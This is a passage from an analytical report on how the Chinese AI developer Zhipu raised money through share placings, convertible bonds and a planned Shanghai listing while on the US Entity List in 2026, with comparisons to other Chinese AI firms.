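Zhipu did not name the chips that trained GLM-5 or its successors in either results announcement. In August it described Chinese chips as a main resource for inference but did not say the same about training, even though it was investing in both. Zhipu is keen to advertise its use of Chinese hardware, so it would probably have mentioned training a flagship model on it. The omission suggests that Zhipu used foreign chips for at least some of the training, but this evidence is weak because the company may prefer not to discuss its suppliers.

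The new data centre could change this. *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026) presents it as part of Beijing's effort to replace restricted Nvidia chips in future AI development, and the Bloomberg report described it as a place to train AI. Zhipu is already training its next main model, which it intends to make larger, but has not disclosed where.

If Zhipu does rent American chips for training, it may find them harder to get. Chen (2026) reported in November, in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, that Washington had extended its controls to some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter. Chen also reported that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new SenseTime model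 by the day of its release, but that work was for running a finished model, which is easier than training one.

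## Has the Entity List kept Chinese AI companies from raising money?

The Entity List has not kept Zhipu from raising money. In July and September 2026 the company raised about HK$71 billion by selling new shares twice and bonds once, around 14 times what its IPO brought in. Zhipu has probably lost some American investors because it is on the list, but it is hard to find a sale that failed or shrank for that reason.

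### The share price after the first day

Zhipu's shares rose more than twentyfold in the six months after their first day of trading, and have since lost most of that gain.

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Market capitalisation (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, close | about 131 | 58 |
| 29 May, day's high | 1,993 | 889 |
| 17 June, close | 1,660 | 740 |
| 22 June, day's high | 2,980 | 1,329 |
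| 11 September, close | 793 | 369 |
| 17 September, close | 740 | 361 |
| 8 December, morning | 395.20 | 193 |

The May and mid-June prices come from 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), and the December price from 第一财经's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026).

The June surge followed the open release of a new model, GLM-5.2. Zhipu offered it through a subscription costing a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). A week later, the model ranked second in the world on Code Arena's web development list. That morning, the shares rose by as much as 42% to HK$2,980, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). Yicai Global dates this record high to 26 June, but Feng published the price on 22 June, so the earlier date must be right.

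Very few shares were changing hands at these prices. About 17 million, less than 4% of the company, were free to trade in June. On 7 July the cornerstone investors' six-month selling ban ended, freeing another 25.68 million (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*). The shares had fallen 14.6% on 6 July.

By 8 December the price was 87% below its peak, though still more than three times the IPO price. The shares Zhipu issued in July and September increased the total by only 9%, so dilution explains little of the fall. Investors may be more worried about January 2027, when the one-year ban on sales by Zhipu's earlier shareholders ends. Those shareholders hold about 178 million H shares, while at most 85 million can trade now. Some investors may be selling before then, but a general loss of enthusiasm for AI stocks could cause a similar fall.

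### The sales of July and September 2026

Zhipu used the high share price to raise money. Buyers in a placing normally get a discount for taking a large block of shares at short notice. The table compares Zhipu's later sales with its IPO. The percentages are of the company after each sale, and the last row assumes that every bondholder exchanges the bonds for shares.

| Sale | New shares (million) | Price per share (HK$) | Part of the company sold | Raised (HK$ billion) |
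|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, January–February | 43.0 | 116.20 | 9.65% | 5.0 |
| Placing, 13 July | 19.8 | 1,588 | 4.25% | 31.4 |
| Placing, 16 September | 22.0 | 714 | 4.50% | 15.7 |
| Convertible bonds, 18 September | 26.4 | 892.50 | 5.1% | 23.6 |

华尔街见闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314.11亿港元* (2026) confirms the July price and total. The placing raised more than six times as much as the IPO, for a stake less than half as large. At the IPO price, Zhipu would have had to issue about 270 million shares to raise that much, well over half the number already in issue.

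The July buyers paid 13% less than the previous day's closing price, yet the shares rose by as much as 9% the next morning (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). The September buyers got a smaller discount of 10%, but the shares fell 9% on the next trading day, to HK$721. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026) reported that Zhipu had already spent all its IPO money and nearly 35% of the July money. By 8 December, the July buyers had lost about three-quarters of their investment and the September buyers about 45%.

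Zhipu has not named any of these buyers. It sold each placing to "at least six" investors, and Hong Kong's rules require a company to name the buyers only if there are fewer than six. The September buyers were all independent of Zhipu and none became a major shareholder, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). These disclosures don't show how much of the money came from Chinese state funds or how much came from abroad.

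More is known about the firms that arranged the sales. In July, Linklaters, a London law firm, advised Zhipu on Hong Kong and US law, and Baker McKenzie, a Chicago-based firm, advised the bank that found the buyers (Baker McKenzie 2026). Large international law firms were evidently willing to work on a share sale by a company on the Entity List. In September the bank was CICC, a Chinese firm, according to 华尔街见闻's *文件显示：智谱拟以每股714港元的价格配售约2197万股H股*. CICC was an obvious choice because it had also worked on the IPO, though American banks may also have stayed away out of caution.

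### What Zhipu owes the bondholders

The convertible bonds are an interest-free loan of RMB20.14 billion (about US$3 billion), which Zhipu must repay in September 2027 unless the buyers take shares instead. Wu (2026), in *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales*, reported that buyers paid 100.5% of the face value, so a buyer who waits for repayment will lose a little money.

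Buyers accepted this because they can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each. If the share price reached HK$1,000, the 26.4 million shares they could claim would be worth HK$26.4 billion, compared with a debt of about HK$23.5 billion. If they converted, Zhipu would issue the shares instead of repaying the debt. Zhipu may also redeem the bonds early, from 18 February 2027, if the shares have traded at HK$1,160 or more on 20 out of 30 trading days. That would push holders to convert, because the shares would be worth more than the repayment.

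Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*, takes the terms as a sign that many investors wanted the shares. That may be partly right, but hedge funds often buy convertible bonds while betting against the shares. They can profit when the share price moves a lot in either direction, as Zhipu's does.

At HK$395, Zhipu's share price would have to rise by about 126% before converting the bonds made sense. None had been converted by the end of November, according to Zhipu's monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). If the price stays low, Zhipu will have to repay the bonds in cash. To raise that cash by selling shares at HK$395, it would have to sell about 60 million shares, more than twice as many as it would issue on conversion.

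Zhipu may not have much of the money left when its bonds fall due. It spent about HK$11 billion of the July proceeds in two months. At that pace, and ignoring its revenue, the rest of the July money and everything it raised in September would last until about August 2027, a month before the bonds are due. Some of the early spending was probably prepayment for computing, so the pace may slow. But Zhipu will likely need to raise money again within a year, and analysts cited by Dina expected it to keep raising money for about three years.

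### The plan to list in Shanghai

Zhipu wants to raise RMB15 billion through a planned listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's market for technology companies. Of that, RMB12 billion is for developing models, RMB2 billion for the platform through which customers use them, and RMB1 billion for working capital.

Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June. By then, Zhipu had reached the end of the coaching that a securities firm must give a company before it lists on the mainland. When some media reported in July that Zhipu had withdrawn, the company called this seriously inconsistent with the facts and said the coaching was complete (可, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*). By the end of November, Zhipu had still not issued any shares in Shanghai.

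The fall in the share price has made the RMB15 billion target harder to reach. Zhipu planned to issue at most 38.8 million shares, about 8% of the enlarged company (Lee, 2026, *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*). To raise the full amount, it would have to sell them at about RMB387 (roughly HK$450) each. In June the Hong Kong price was several times that. At the December price the sale would raise only about RMB13 billion, unless mainland investors paid more than Hong Kong ones, as they often do for technology companies.

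Lee saw the Shanghai plan as preparation for the long term rather than a response to an immediate need, because Zhipu still had HK$2.84 billion of its IPO money at the end of May. That view was reasonable at the time, but the money was gone by mid-September.

The Chinese authorities have made such listings easier. On 17 June the Shanghai exchange published rules letting developers of large AI models use a listing route for companies without much revenue, according to 钛媒体's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*. Under this route, which dates from 2019, companies qualify on their market value and research instead of their profits. Until mid-2025 only drug developers had used it. The change is a form of state support, but it helps the whole industry, including companies not on the Entity List.

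### How other Chinese AI companies raised money

Two other AI companies went public in Hong Kong while on the Entity List, SenseTime in 2021 and 4Paradigm in 2023. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which, like Zhipu, develop language models, do not appear to have been on the list when they raised the sums below. The table gives one major fundraising for each company, not everything it has raised.

| Company | US restrictions at the time | Raised | Main investors | State money |
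|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Entity List; Treasury ban on American investment | HK$5.8 billion, IPO, December 2021 | SoftBank and Alibaba before the IPO | Several state-backed cornerstone investors |
| 4Paradigm | Entity List | HK$1.0 billion, IPO, September 2023 | HongShan before the IPO | State banks among earlier backers |
| MiniMax | Not on the Entity List | HK$4.8 billion, IPO, January 2026 | Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo | No reliable total |
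| Moonshot | Not on the Entity List | US$500 million, private round, late 2025 | IDG Capital, Alibaba, Tencent | No reliable total |
| DeepSeek | Apparently not on the Entity List | Over RMB50 billion, private round, June 2026 | Founder Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, the battery maker CATL | None among the investors named |

SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, shows the difference between the Entity List and an investment ban. The Commerce Department listed it in October 2019, and it was still able to prepare a large IPO. On 10 December 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from buying its securities. The ban delayed the sale by about two weeks, and SenseTime reopened it without American investors and listed on 30 December. It raised HK$5.8 billion, close to the HK$6.0 billion maximum it had first planned. Cornerstone investors bought about two-thirds of the shares, so Chinese state money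 probably helped rescue the sale.

4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses, is a weaker test. It listed about six months after the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in March 2023, and raised only HK$1.0 billion. But it had been trying to list since 2021, and its early applications lapsed before it was added, so its slow progress is weak evidence of the Entity List's effect.

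MiniMax is the best comparison because it listed in the same market one day after Zhipu. At its offer price of HK$165, the 314 million shares MiniMax had by July would have been worth HK$51.8 billion. Zhipu's July share count, valued at its own offer price, gives the same total. The Entity List did not obviously reduce what investors would pay for Zhipu.

There are some signs that Zhipu's shares initially sold at a discount. MiniMax's 2024 revenue was about US$30 million, less than Zhipu's, so investors paid more for each dollar of its sales. MiniMax's shares also roughly doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose about 13%. This could reflect caution about the Entity List, but the two businesses also differ a lot. MiniMax earned much of its revenue from consumers abroad, and Zhipu depended on installing models for Chinese organisations.

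Any discount had disappeared by the summer. Chan's figures for the shares freed in July imply that MiniMax was worth very roughly HK$100 billion, when Zhipu was worth about HK$800 billion. If being on the Entity List were a serious handicap with investors, Zhipu should have been worth less than MiniMax.

Chinese labs can also raise large sums privately, as DeepSeek did in June 2026. Its first outside round brought in more than RMB50 billion, according to 21世纪经济报道's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied RMB20 billion of that, and the outside investors got no voting rights. Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, raised about RMB60 billion from its July and September share sales, at least as much as DeepSeek raised from outsiders. But Zhipu had to give the buyers voting rights, and most of them have lost money so far.

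### Why investors kept buying

A general rush into AI stocks explains most of Zhipu's ability to raise money. On the day Zhipu launched its July placing, the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX was selling HK$7.1 billion of new shares at an even larger discount, and its price rose too. Cao says it is increasingly common for newly listed Chinese technology companies to sell more shares so soon. Zhipu and MiniMax also tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that investors are trading the industry at least as much as either company. 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%* links to reports that both fell by more than 8% on 25 November, rose by at least 10% the next day, and were up more than 20% the day after that.

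Zhipu's models probably explain why it did better than most of the others. The shares jumped when GLM-5.2 came out, and the company has continued to attract customers. By early November, GLM models were processing more than 60% of the text handled by openly available models on Databricks, an American data and AI platform. The Entity List does not stop American businesses from using Zhipu's models. But GLM's share of use on Databricks had been growing since July, while Zhipu's stock price was collapsing. Demand for the models can explain why investors were interested in Zhipu, but not why they valued it at HK$1.3 trillion in June and HK$193 billion in December.

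The shortage of tradable shares probably let Zhipu sell its July shares for much more than they would have fetched in a larger market. But the shortage can't fully explain Zhipu's access to money, because the company sold another HK$15.7 billion of shares in September. By then the number of tradable shares had more than tripled since June, and buyers still paid six times the IPO price.

It is harder to credit Zhipu's fundraising to state support prompted by the Entity List designation, because state funds were already investing heavily before it. Zhipu has also raised far larger amounts since the IPO. Unless state funds are among the unnamed buyers, they have provided only about 6% of the money Zhipu has raised. If they have neither bought nor sold shares, their stake has shrunk to about 17%. State money mattered most in the last year before the IPO, when Zhipu had large losses and no public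 market for its shares.

The evidence shows that other investors were willing to replace American ones, but the Entity List may still have hurt Zhipu's fundraising. American venture funds could not buy a private stake after January 2025, and Zhipu kept American buyers out of its IPO. With American investors, it might have sold its shares for more, or relied less on local governments in early 2025.

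### The warnings of September 2026

Zhipu's September sale came days after a US government advisory named the company, Dina reported. That month, Anthropic published a report on developers training their models on the outputs of competitors' models. Accusations like these could matter to investors because they raise the chance of tougher US restrictions.

Neither stopped Zhipu from selling all the shares and bonds it had planned to sell, and it received the full amount. The discount on the shares was smaller than in July, and the bond buyers accepted a return of zero or slightly less. If the advisory had frightened investors, Zhipu would probably have had to offer better terms.

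The advisory could still have lowered the share price before Zhipu set the terms, and the discount would not reflect that. The 9% drop on 14 September doesn't show whether the advisory had an effect either, because shares often fall to the placing price after a large sale, and Zhipu's fell almost exactly to it. They then rose 5.9% on 16 September and 2.8% the next day, when investors were reacting to Yicai Global's news of a higher revenue forecast.
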